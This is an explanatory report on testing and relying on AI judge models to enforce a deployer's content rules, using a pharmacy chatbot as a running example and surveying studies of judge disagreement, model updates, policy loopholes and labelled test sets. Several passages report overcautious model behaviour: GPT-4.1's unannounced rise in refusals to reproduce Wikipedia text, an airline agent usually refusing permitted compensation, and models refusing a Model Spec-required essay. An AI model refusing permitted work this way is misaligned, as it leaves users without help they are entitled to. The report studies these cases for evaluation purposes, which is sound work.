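For disagreement to reach 85%, each judge would have to be wrong about 32% of the time. Mistakes could therefore explain much of the disagreement on many of the 20 rules, but they are less likely to explain it on the two worst. The judges had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, and current frontier models would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Broad readers by default

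The models also differed in how broadly they read a rule without guidance. To measure this, the researchers had each model judge the conversations with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched.

All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, some more strongly than others, but the lean also depended on the rule. Broad readings dominated completely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

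How a judge would apply the pharmacy's dosage rule is hard to predict from this experiment. The experiment's broad reading corresponds to purposivism, the legal approach of following a law's purpose, but it also tends to extend a rule's scope. For the dosage rule, following the purpose and extending the scope can lead to opposite rulings. A judge that extends "dosages" as far as possible might block advice to take a tablet with food, while one that follows the owner's purpose would allow the ibuprofen answer, which the wording forbids.

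Next, the researchers tried to reduce disagreement by telling every judge to use the same method of interpretation. The 12 methods were the narrow and broad readings and ten more specific conventions that courts use, such as the omitted-case canon, which tells the reader not to add anything the text leaves out. The researchers tested the methods on the five rules that had produced the highest panel entropy.

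On all five rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it on the humanity rule.

Any change to the prompt might have produced some of that improvement. The researchers had picked these five rules because the judges disagreed about them so much without guidance, and they didn't test an instruction of similar length that had nothing to do with interpretation. Their claim that narrowing the set of permitted methods can never raise the entropy is also too strong. Suppose nine out of ten methods lead to "violation" and one leads to "allowed", so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the panel may use only the method that leads to "allowed" and one of the other nine, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

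Judges that share a method for interpreting rules can still be wrong. The narrow and broad readings produced opposite verdicts on some conversations, so a deployer who chooses a method to make judges agree is also choosing some of the outcomes. He and colleagues similarly concede that their automatic rewriting of rules made verdicts more consistent but didn't guarantee that they matched what the rule's author intended.

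### Setting the values in a policy against each other

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document about how the company's models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests it for weak points using requests that bring two legitimate values into conflict. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and language models wrote a request for each pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or give sound business advice, but probably not both. Each request also had two other versions, one pushing the model towards each value.

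Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of these scores measured how far the twelve diverged. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then received the whole Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

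| Requests | At least one of the five answers failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| All twelve models diverged strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's models diverged strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Requests on which OpenAI's models diverged strongly were almost five times as likely as randomly sampled ones to make all five models violate the Model Spec. The rate rose from 0.7% for the least divergent requests to 9.7% for the most divergent. The researchers reason that if five quite different answers all violate the text, the text is probably at fault. In one of their examples, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. It doesn't list the risk in question, so a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

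The table supports a weaker conclusion, though. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample (1.1 / 23.9) and 6.2% of the time in the sample where OpenAI's models diverged (5.1 / 82.1). All five failed together more often in the divergent sample mainly because failures of every kind were more common there. A provocative request could make models diverge and also break a clear rule. Even among the most divergent requests, about 90% received at least one answer that the majority of judges accepted.

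The three judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and a multi-judge version of kappa was 0.42. The totals imply that Claude flagged and o3 passed about 23% of all answers, while o3 flagged and Claude passed 10%, so Claude wasn't simply stricter.

The choice of judge greatly affected the main result. When one objection from any of the three judges was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4% of the most divergent requests, instead of 9.7%.

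In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change. o3 rated the result compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude rated it non-compliant because omitting well-established theories conflicts with factual accuracy. In another case, a chatbot invented an example of how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 treated it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. In the pharmacy example, judge models could easily disagree in a similar way over whether explaining a packet's label counts as medical advice.

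The researchers read cases where judge models disagreed and attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the rule rather than to details the judges missed. This conclusion can't be checked against official answers because, as *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes, the Model Spec has no ground truth.

AI developers wrote both texts for models that have to handle almost any request. A shop's policy covers fewer topics, which might make disagreement less common. But the shop has no team to look for conflicts between its rules, so disagreement could also be more common. Neither experiment tested a policy written by an untrained deployer.

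### A policy on which models mostly agreed

Judges agreed much more often about the rules of Bluesky, a social network. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Bluesky posts and gave them to models that can read text and images. A model had to choose a label for each post, such as "rude", "threat" or "safe". The full policy, also written by professionals, had about 3,000 words and 177 rules. It combined Bluesky's labels and community guidelines with detailed rules from a company that supplies its automatic moderation.

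Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, and it was higher on the other posts. AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when one label is very common, so 0.78 isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.42 for the Model Spec.

Models also mostly agreed when they received only the label definitions, which total 242 words, so the detailed policy does not seem to be the main reason for this agreement. The detail mainly made them more accurate and less likely to flag harmless posts. The cases may explain more of the difference from the Model Spec study. Most posts on a social network are harmless, and many of the moderated ones are plainly sexual or violent, whereas the Model Spec researchers searched for difficult requests.

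The researchers asked the models to cite the parts of the policy behind their verdicts. Gemma and Qwen cited similar rules when they agreed and noticeably different ones when they didn't. One post combined a crude insult about Christ with an insult to the reader. Gemma labelled it "intolerance" because it attacked Christian sentiment, and Qwen "rude" because of the language. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Like a judge's other written reasons, these citations are weak evidence of what caused the verdicts.

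Two of the researchers then separately judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.27. On posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. The original annotators had agreed much more closely on the basic question of whether a post was safe, with a kappa of 0.81. This suggests that many of the disputed posts were difficult for people too.

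How much these disputes matter depends on what the deployer does with the label. If a forum removes posts labeled either "rude" or "intolerance", the insult is removed whichever label the model picks. If the forum hides rude posts but bans users for intolerance, whether the user is banned depends on which model the forum chose.

### Advice divides judges more than violence does

Judges seem to agree particularly badly about advice, which is what the pharmacy's chatbot gives. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges about 350 questions with a chatbot's answers. Most of the questions were about regulated advice, such as finance, or automated decisions, such as whom to hire. The rest were about violence, self-harm and crime. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including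 whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it contained enough warnings.

The next table shows agreement among the six judges on whether an answer was safe. Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa.

| Language | Advice and decisions: same verdict | Alpha | Violence and crime: same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| French | 77.0% | −0.02 | 90.0% | 0.61 |
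| Arabic | 79.1% | −0.01 | 91.2% | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 75.3% | −0.03 | 89.5% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 77.7% | −0.04 | 90.3% | 0.42 |

The table omits Farsi because its published figures for advice are identical to the French ones in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Any two judges gave the same verdict on an advice answer about three-quarters of the time on average, but this was no better than chance because most verdicts were "safe". Much of this result may be due to one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give regulated advice at all. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called 80% of them unsafe, the average pair would agree 73% of the time, and alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be below zero.

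In that case the judges disagree more about whether a chatbot may give such advice in general than about individual answers. The pharmacy's owner can settle that general question in the policy. If the rule only requires "safe" answers, the answer depends on which judge the owner uses.

Language affected agreement between judges less than topic did, but it could still change how a single judge interpreted a criterion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English answer safe although it lacked warnings, but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked them.

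### When a clear rule splits the panel

Some researchers use disagreement between judges to find badly written passages. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes having models from several companies apply a long policy to real conversations, then tracing each disagreement to a section of the policy. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that judges can disagree without any of them being wrong, and treats disagreement as a measure of what the text leaves open.

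Disagreement among judges indicates an unclear rule only if all the judges apply the text competently. Suppose the chatbot names a dose for a customer who says "I don't have a prescription". Four judges return "violation", and the fifth returns "allowed" because it overlooks the word "don't". The panel entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as if one judge in five had interpreted the rule to mean that a prescription for antibiotics covers sleeping tablets. Only the disagreement about antibiotics is a reason to reword the rule.

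Judges can also interpret a rule correctly and still disagree because their training gave them different expectations about safety. When Alloula and colleagues tested models on altered policies, some adapted to a new definition of "unsafe" far better than others. A panel with both kinds of model would disagree on cases that the policy clearly decides, such as the pharmacy's methadone warning.

The rule's owner can use disagreements between judges to choose which conversations to read, but has to read them to find the cause. The rule is unclear if the owner can defend both verdicts from its wording, but if one verdict contradicts the wording, that judge made a mistake. Telling these cases apart is hard because the person who wrote the rule may dismiss a reasonable reading as a mistake.

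### When every judge agrees

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of ten judges, based on five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

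10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was higher among stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of cases, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases, the chance that both are wrong is:

independent errors: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%

correlation of 0.56: 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (4.8 / 8). A pharmacy that added a second judge of this kind to catch the first one's mistakes would miss more than half of them. Some of the shared errors may be errors in the labels, since good judges will all appear wrong on a mislabelled case. Such label errors could change the 60% figure considerably, because each judge is wrong only 8% of the time.

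Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company, so choosing a second judge from another company does little to reduce shared errors. Frontier and small open models shared far fewer, with an average correlation of 0.07. A small model can therefore reveal problems that another frontier model would miss, but it is also more likely to be wrong when it disagrees. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar effect in a larger panel, where nine judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

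Judges can also agree on a reading that the rule's author never intended. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev and another decision model with three general-purpose judges on seven collections of texts that people had rated. In all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On essays by language learners, the judges had all received the same written criteria, and all rated much more harshly than people did. People put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor the general-purpose judges put more than about 4% there.

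One possible reason is that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the errors and call it exploratory. One version of the second decision model matched human raters on the essays using the same criteria, which is evidence against the explanation. But its training data included other human ratings, and it may have learned similar conventions from them.

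The ibuprofen answer fits this pattern. The pharmacy's staff all know that reading out a packet is fine, but five competent judges would all return "violation", so the panel's entropy would be zero.

Models can even agree on behaviour that the text explicitly rejects. In the stress test, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, the Model Spec required them to write it, because it includes a rule to present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion and a comparable example involving a tobacco company. The models may have been following shared expectations from their training instead of the text. The researchers' reading is arguably open to dispute, though, because the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy.

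### Replacing or updating the judge

If judge models disagree about a rule, replacing one with another can change what the rule does in practice, and so can switching to a new version of the same model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. For each model, they compared the old version's top 30% of proposals with the new version's.

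| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Slightly stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient, but almost all scores identical | 59% |

If a new version's top picks were random, 70% of the old ones would drop out, so these changes are large. Rerunning the old version would also change some picks, although repeated scores from the same version agreed well.

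After the update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so a deployer who only sampled the written reasons would have seen nothing wrong. The new version could still tell good proposals from bad, since it found more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones when the researchers asked it to list them. Its scores for proposals no longer reflected this difference, although it used its scores normally on code reviews.

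Newer versions weren't consistently stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same in essay grading. All five updates it examined changed how severely the model graded, but in no consistent direction, even within one company. A deployer therefore can't prepare for an update by adjusting every threshold the same way. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), an audit of twenty models that reviewed research papers, recommends fixing the model version and rechecking any score threshold for each new version. This matters most to a pharmacy that uses a decision model. If the owner blocks answers that score above 0.7, that threshold may block more or fewer answers after an update.

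The moderation built into a provider's models can change without an announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social topics and counted the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 showed no such increase, and neither did OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text.

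Each topic had about ten pages, and each page was tried only once per round, so that rise amounts to roughly four more refusals. Single tries are unreliable: GPT-4.1 had not refused a page on anti-abortion movements in earlier rounds, but refused it in 75 of 100 repeated attempts. The moderation endpoint, by contrast, stayed constant between its public updates.

These refusals are only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were asked to repeat an encyclopedia rather than apply a deployer's policy. Still, a model that refuses one month and complies the next may be the same one applying the pharmacy's rule. A deployer who can select a fixed version avoids unannounced changes to the model until the provider withdraws that version.

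Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version of a judge model before switching to it, using about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases from the deployer's field. The deployer first checks whether the new version still uses the full range of scores, and rejects it if not. If the ranking of the cases has changed by more than a rerun would change it, the deployer has to score them again. If the scores have only shifted up or down, a new threshold is enough. For yes/no verdicts, the equivalent is to run the old and new versions on the same conversations and read the ones where the verdict changes.

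## Testing a rule before deployment

A deployer can check a rule for faults by reading its text, or by running a judge on sample cases and checking the verdicts. Reading the text can reveal gaps and double meanings, but not that a particular judge overlooks the word "don't". Running cases can reveal this only if at least one case contains "don't".

### Four questions for every clause

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited two customer-service policies, one for an airline and one for a shop, from the tau-squared benchmark (τ²-bench), in which AI agents deal with simulated customers. An agent succeeds at a task if it does what the benchmark's developers marked as correct, so the scoring assumes the policy allows only one correct outcome.

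Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation (scope), whether it deals with edge cases (boundary), whether it is clear how it combines with other clauses (composition), and whether it depends on something that nobody wrote down (assumption). The audit looked for loopholes, meaning places where a competent reader could justify more than one action, and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of loophole | Example | Number found |
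|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | Agents may not modify a basic economy flight, but may they cancel it and book another? | 4 |
| The policy covers the topic but not an edge case | If a new flight costs the same, does the customer still need to give a payment method? | 6 |
| Two clear rules conflict | In a pharmacy: "Always answer questions about products we sell" and "Do not discuss dosages" | 0 |
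| A rule depends on an undefined idea | A customer may cancel "within the last 24 hrs", but counted from when? | 4 |
| Nobody knows whether two permitted steps may follow each other | May a customer upgrade from basic economy and then change the flight? | 3 |

Cao found all 17 loopholes by reading the text, before looking at any agent's behaviour. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, then attempted each of the 164 tasks four times. Five of the loopholes, all in the airline policy, turned up in failed attempts that a competent employee could have defended. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

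One rule lets an agent offer compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The developers had assumed that customers who kept their reservation could also be compensated, but GPT-5 usually refused. In one attempt, it changed the flights first and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. The attempt still failed because the developers hadn't expected the change.

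The models succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the other airline tasks. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from three of the seven tasks, where the models succeeded in only 2 of 36 attempts. On the other four they succeeded in 29 of 48, or 60%, which is better than on the unaffected tasks. A loophole lowers the score only when the models' usual reading of the policy differs from the developers'. Some failures were also unrelated to the policy, since Kimi's attempts at one compensation task ended in technical errors before it reached the decision. Cao's consistency figures fit a loophole better, since repeated attempts by the same model varied about 1.6 times as much on the affected tasks as on the others.

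The list has some outside support. When the benchmark's developers released a new version, they revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. A random selection of 29 tasks would include all seven only 1.6% of the time. The developers also settled the upgrade question in opposite ways in two tasks, without changing the policy.

The shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected any task because the software blocked both. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer may cancel an order after modifying it, but once an agent modifies an order, its status is no longer "pending" and the software rejects further changes. The shop's software makes 32 such checks and the airline's makes 18. The airline's policy warns agents that the software does not check who is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. The loopholes in the shop's policy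 could still affect tasks if someone changed the software.

Two policies are too few to show why only one caused trouble, since the shop's was both simpler and more tightly checked. Cao, the paper's only author, decided which readings were defensible, using AI tools to suggest candidates. Another reader might have produced a different list. Nobody knows how many of the 12 loopholes without observed effects would ever matter. Still, the four questions take little effort to ask, though the pharmacy's owner should probably have a colleague ask them.

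### Contradictions between documents

Asking about every combination of clauses is impractical when a company's rules are spread over dozens of documents. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches such collections for contradictions. Two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A leave rule for professors and a stricter one for temporary staff are compatible, because nobody is subject to both.

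One of the test collections, a local government's personnel policies, has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, so CLASH starts by narrowing them down. A language model adds a sentence to each clause about what it does and whom it applies to, and writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The tool then pairs the original clause with real clauses that resemble either it or the imaginary one. A cheap model screens these pairs, and a stronger one rereads each remaining pair together with the five clauses on either side, because an apparent contradiction is often a general rule and its exception.

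The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies. With GPT-5.1 as the final reader, CLASH found 76 of them and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The researchers also gave two other models a whole document and asked for contradictions, as a deployer might do with a chatbot. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but at least 86% of their reports were false alarms.

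Planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones, and the researchers didn't count certain wrong pairs involving a planted clause as false alarms. The tool did find five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's rules and two in a US federal agency's. In one, two university policies require different forms for the same report of discrimination. In another, one rule allows the dismissal of non-permanent employees without a right to file a grievance, while a second lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. This example is more debatable because a lawyer might be able to reconcile the two rules.

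The owner of a pharmacy with ten rules has only 45 pairs to compare and can do it by hand in an evening. The tool would be more useful to a chain with hundreds of rules. A policy without contradictions can still have gaps, double meanings and rules that its author would regret.

### Building a labelled test set

Testing a rule on cases requires correct verdicts to compare with the judge's. The owner should label the cases with these verdicts before seeing the judge's decisions, to avoid being influenced by them. The engineer Hamel Husain, cited in Willison (2024), recommends having one subject expert give a yes/no answer and a written reason for each case. One person labels more consistently than a group, and the reasons will help the owner rewrite the rule. But one person's labels can't show whether other people read the rule differently.

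*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large company does this. Specialists label a "golden set" of content, which deliberately has a higher share of rare and borderline items than the site. To check for gaps in the set, Pinterest sorts images into 256 groups by similarity and counts how many groups appear in it. The pharmacy could instead use a list of topics, such as packet doses, missed tablets, children, pregnancy and drinking alcohol with a medicine.

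Boundary cases work well as pairs of conversations that differ in one fact. For example, the customer has a prescription for the medicine in one conversation and for a different medicine in the other. In another pair, the patient is 40 in one conversation and 4 in the other. If the verdict should change but doesn't, the owner knows which fact the judge missed.

The set also needs ordinary cases, with a separate score. Majumdar and colleagues did this for Bluesky, scoring models separately on random posts, moderated posts and "near-moderated" ones. Only a random sample of real conversations can provide an estimate of how often the judge will be wrong in use, and even a perfect result on a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a judge gets 100 random cases right. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which 100 correct verdicts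 in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

| Random cases, all judged correctly | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 3% covers errors of every kind. If only 2 in 100 conversations contain a violation, a sample of 100 will contain about two, too few to estimate how often the judge misses violations. The owner would need to sample about 5,000 conversations at random to get 100 violations. Boundary cases supply violations from far fewer conversations, but the owner chose them for being hard, so the judge's score on them isn't its error rate in everyday use.

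Accuracy alone can also hide a choice that the owner should make. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 two prompts for Pinterest's policy on adult content and compared its results with those of a single non-specialist reviewer. With one prompt, GPT-5 caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violating content than the reviewer but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the acceptable content. With the other, it wrongly flagged slightly less of the acceptable content but caught 10.3 points less of the violating content. A pharmacy would have to decide whether missing violations or wrongly flagging acceptable content is worse.

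Labels become outdated when the rule changes. Pinterest's specialists relabel the whole set under the new policy and compare the old and new labels to see what the change does before any judge applies it. If the owner keeps rewording a rule until it passes the same 40 cases, the final score will be too high, so some cases should stay unused until the end.

### When informed people disagree about a label

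Suppose five pharmacists consider whether tablets with a little codeine are "strong painkillers". Three say yes and two say no. The usual practice is to record "yes" as the correct label and count a "no" from the AI judge as an error.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, object that this throws away information. A 3–2 vote could come from five people with firm, opposing views, or from five people who think both answers are reasonable and pick one because they have to. They prove that nobody can distinguish these cases using such votes unless the instructions specify what to do when both answers fit. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces the problem to ambiguity and vagueness.

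*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares two ways of choosing a judge. One picks the judge that best matches the answers people give when forced to choose only one, and the other picks the judge that best matches the full set of answers people find reasonable. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxic comments ranked seventh by forced answers.

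However, the people in these datasets had given only forced answers, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers those people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions. The 31% is therefore a possible loss under some of those assumptions, not an observed loss.

The main recommendation is that people who label cases should have a third option, "maybe", and be told to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The deployer then decides separately what the software should do with those cases. For example, the pharmacy might block "maybe" answers about doses but send those about side effects. If a deployer already has labels collected without the "maybe" option, collecting new labels both with and without it for a small part of the set can correct much of the bias. About 100 cases were enough in the experiments.

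The owner of a pharmacy can also rule that codeine tablets count. That settles the label, but the judge isn't given the labels, so the ruling doesn't help it until the owner adds it to the policy. The owner's views may also shift (criteria drift), so it is worth relabelling a few cases a week later without looking at the old answers.

Pinterest treats low agreement between its reviewers, measured by kappa, as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training is poor. When reviewers agree with one another but not with the specialists, Pinterest looks for a shared misunderstanding. The pharmacy's staff could compare their labels the same way.

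### Changing the case instead of the rule

A judge may react to features of a case that are irrelevant to the rule, such as the case's length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that tests for this. The software takes a judge and some cases, and creates variants of the cases with extra spaces, different wording or a different length, none of which should affect the verdict. It also repeats cases unchanged, and rewrites some answers to reverse the correct verdict. A person can accept, edit or reject each variant before it goes to the judge.

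The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all four. On a benchmark about threats to public safety, the judges recognised on average half of the answers the software had rewritten to reverse the verdict. On records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations the software had inserted, and the other three judges caught 14.

These results are rough because most tests used only ten cases, and a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. The researchers conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes, but their scores measure how often verdicts match an expected label, not how often verdicts change. A judge that gets a case wrong and keeps the same verdict after a layout change therefore appears to fail the layout test. On one benchmark, the judges averaged only 68% on unchanged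 duplicates, compared with 50% to 62% on versions with a new layout, so much of the error was present without any layout change.

The test cases that the software generates also need checking. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records where it had inserted violations, partly because the model that wrote them tended to avoid producing harmful content. Without this review, a deployer could mistake faults in the test for errors by the judge.

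The tests cost little to run. Eight tests on ten cases take 80 requests, and the paper's figures imply that a full set of tests on one benchmark cost about 11 cents with the cheapest judge and $2 with the most expensive. But someone has to install the software, prepare the cases and read the variants, which would be difficult for a shop without technical staff.

### A complete test of the pharmacy's rule

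Suppose the pharmacy's owner tests the dosage rule with help from two pharmacists. (All the results in this example are invented.) The owner first writes down what counts as passing, as Pinterest's engineers do. The judge must not let through any answer that could seriously harm someone, and it may wrongly block at most one of 20 ordinary answers.

One of the pharmacists then asks the four questions about the rule "Do not discuss dosages unless the customer has a prescription or a pharmacist has approved it."

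| Question | What they notice |
|---|---|
| Does it cover the situation? | A mother asks about her son's medicine. The prescription is his, but she is the customer. |
| Does it deal with edge cases? | A customer's prescription ran out last year. |
| Is it clear how it combines with other rules? | Another rule tells the chatbot to answer every question about the shop's products. |
| What does it take for granted? | The judge would have to know about a pharmacist's approval, but it receives only the policy, the conversation and the draft answer. |

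The last discovery is the most serious. No pharmacist takes part in the chats, so the judge cannot tell whether one has approved an answer, and half of the "unless" clause can never apply. An hour of reading revealed this fault, which a better judge could not fix. The owner also replaces the ambiguous "it" with "the answer" and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged for now.

Next, the owner collects 20 ordinary questions from the shop's emails and writes 20 boundary cases, each with a draft answer from the chatbot. Every case gets one label for what the owner wants to happen to the answer and a second for what the rule requires as written. The two pharmacists separately fill in the second label for the boundary cases. The judge then decides every case three times.

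| Case | Owner wants | Rule requires | Judge's three verdicts | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription; the chatbot repeats the limit on an ibuprofen packet | Send | Violation | Violation each time | The wording misses the owner's intention |
| Prescription for antibiotics; the chatbot gives a dose of sleeping tablets | Block | The readers disagree | Allowed each time | The rule has several readings |
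| "I don't have a prescription"; the chatbot names a dose of a strong painkiller | Block | Violation | Allowed each time | The judge misapplies the rule |
| Prescription for the medicine in question; the chatbot repeats its dose | Send | Allowed | Allowed, violation, allowed | The judge varies at random |

The owner needs the second label to tell these causes apart. If they had recorded only what should happen to each answer, the ibuprofen case would look like a mistake by the judge, even though the judge followed the rule.

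Suppose the three readers disagree about what the rule requires in 6 of the 40 cases. In 7 of the other 34, they agree, but the rule requires something the owner doesn't want. The judge misapplies the rule in 2 cases and wavers in 3. In each of those 3, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the jitter is:

(3 × 2/3) / 40 = 5%

To test an equivalent rewrite, the owner uses the affirmative version of the rule, which starts "Every answer that discusses a dosage must meet at least one of these conditions". The judge decides the 40 cases again, and 5 verdicts differ from those in its first run with the old wording. The excess flip rate is 12.5% − 5% = 7.5 points, which is above the 5 points that Weng and colleagues considered significant. But 5 flips in 40 are compatible with a true flip rate from 4% to 27%, so a test of this size can detect only a very unstable judge. The owner learns more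 by reading the five conversations. If the judge now blocks the painkiller answer that it let through before, that is a reason to prefer the new wording, provided it also works on fresh cases.

Finally, the owner gives the cases to two other judges, a leading model from a different company and a small open one. The three judges disagree on 10 cases. In 5 of these, the owner and a pharmacist can defend either verdict from the text, and they had already noticed 4 of the 5 when they compared labels. The fifth is new to them and depends on whether "take it with food" is advice about a dosage. In the other 5 cases, at least one judge contradicted the rule. All three judges block the ibuprofen answer, so this step doesn't reveal that fault.

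The next table shows which sources of error each step can reveal and what it costs.

| Step | Wording misses intention | Several readings | Judge misapplies rule | Random variation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions | Partly | Yes | No | No | 1 hour |
| Labelled cases, one run | Yes | Yes, if colleagues label separately | Yes | No | 3.5 hours, 40 requests |
| Two more runs | No | No | No | Yes | 80 requests |
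| Equivalent rewrite | No | No | Partly | No | 30 minutes, 40 requests |
| Two more judges | No | Partly | Partly | No | 1 hour, 80 requests |

The work takes about six hours. If each of the 240 requests contains 1,500 tokens (about 1,100 words) and each reply 200, the total cost is about $3 at the price Dev and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.5. The main difficulty is sending 240 requests without a programmer. If the software company offers no way to test many cases at once, the owner could paste the 20 boundary cases into the test window twice and skip the rewrite and the extra judges. The four questions and the labelled cases reveal most of what the owner can fix. An owner who works alone has more reason to keep the extra judges, since they partly replace colleagues.

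The judge let through a dose of a strong painkiller for a customer without a prescription, so the rule fails the test and the owner doesn't switch it on. A different judge might correct the 2 cases where the rule was misapplied, but the other 13 come from the rule's wording. Until there is a better rule, the chatbot can refer all questions about doses to a pharmacist. Even if the rule had passed with all 20 ordinary cases right, its error rate could still have been as high as 14%. That result would justify a trial in which a pharmacist reads the conversations, but not leaving the judge unsupervised.

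### Do test scores predict errors in use?

No known study has compared an AI judge's test score before launch with its error rate in use under the same policy, whether or not experts wrote the policy. There are good reasons to expect performance in testing and in use to differ. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) reports a moderation system's accuracy on 1,500 test cases, but does not treat it as an estimate of accuracy in use, because the mix of test cases differs from that in live traffic.

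The share of a judge's blocks that are correct can depend heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable answers. In a test set with 100 of each, it blocks 90 violations and 2 acceptable answers, so 98% of its blocks are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 real conversations contain a violation, the same judge blocks 9 violations and about 20 acceptable answers, so only 31% of its blocks are correct.

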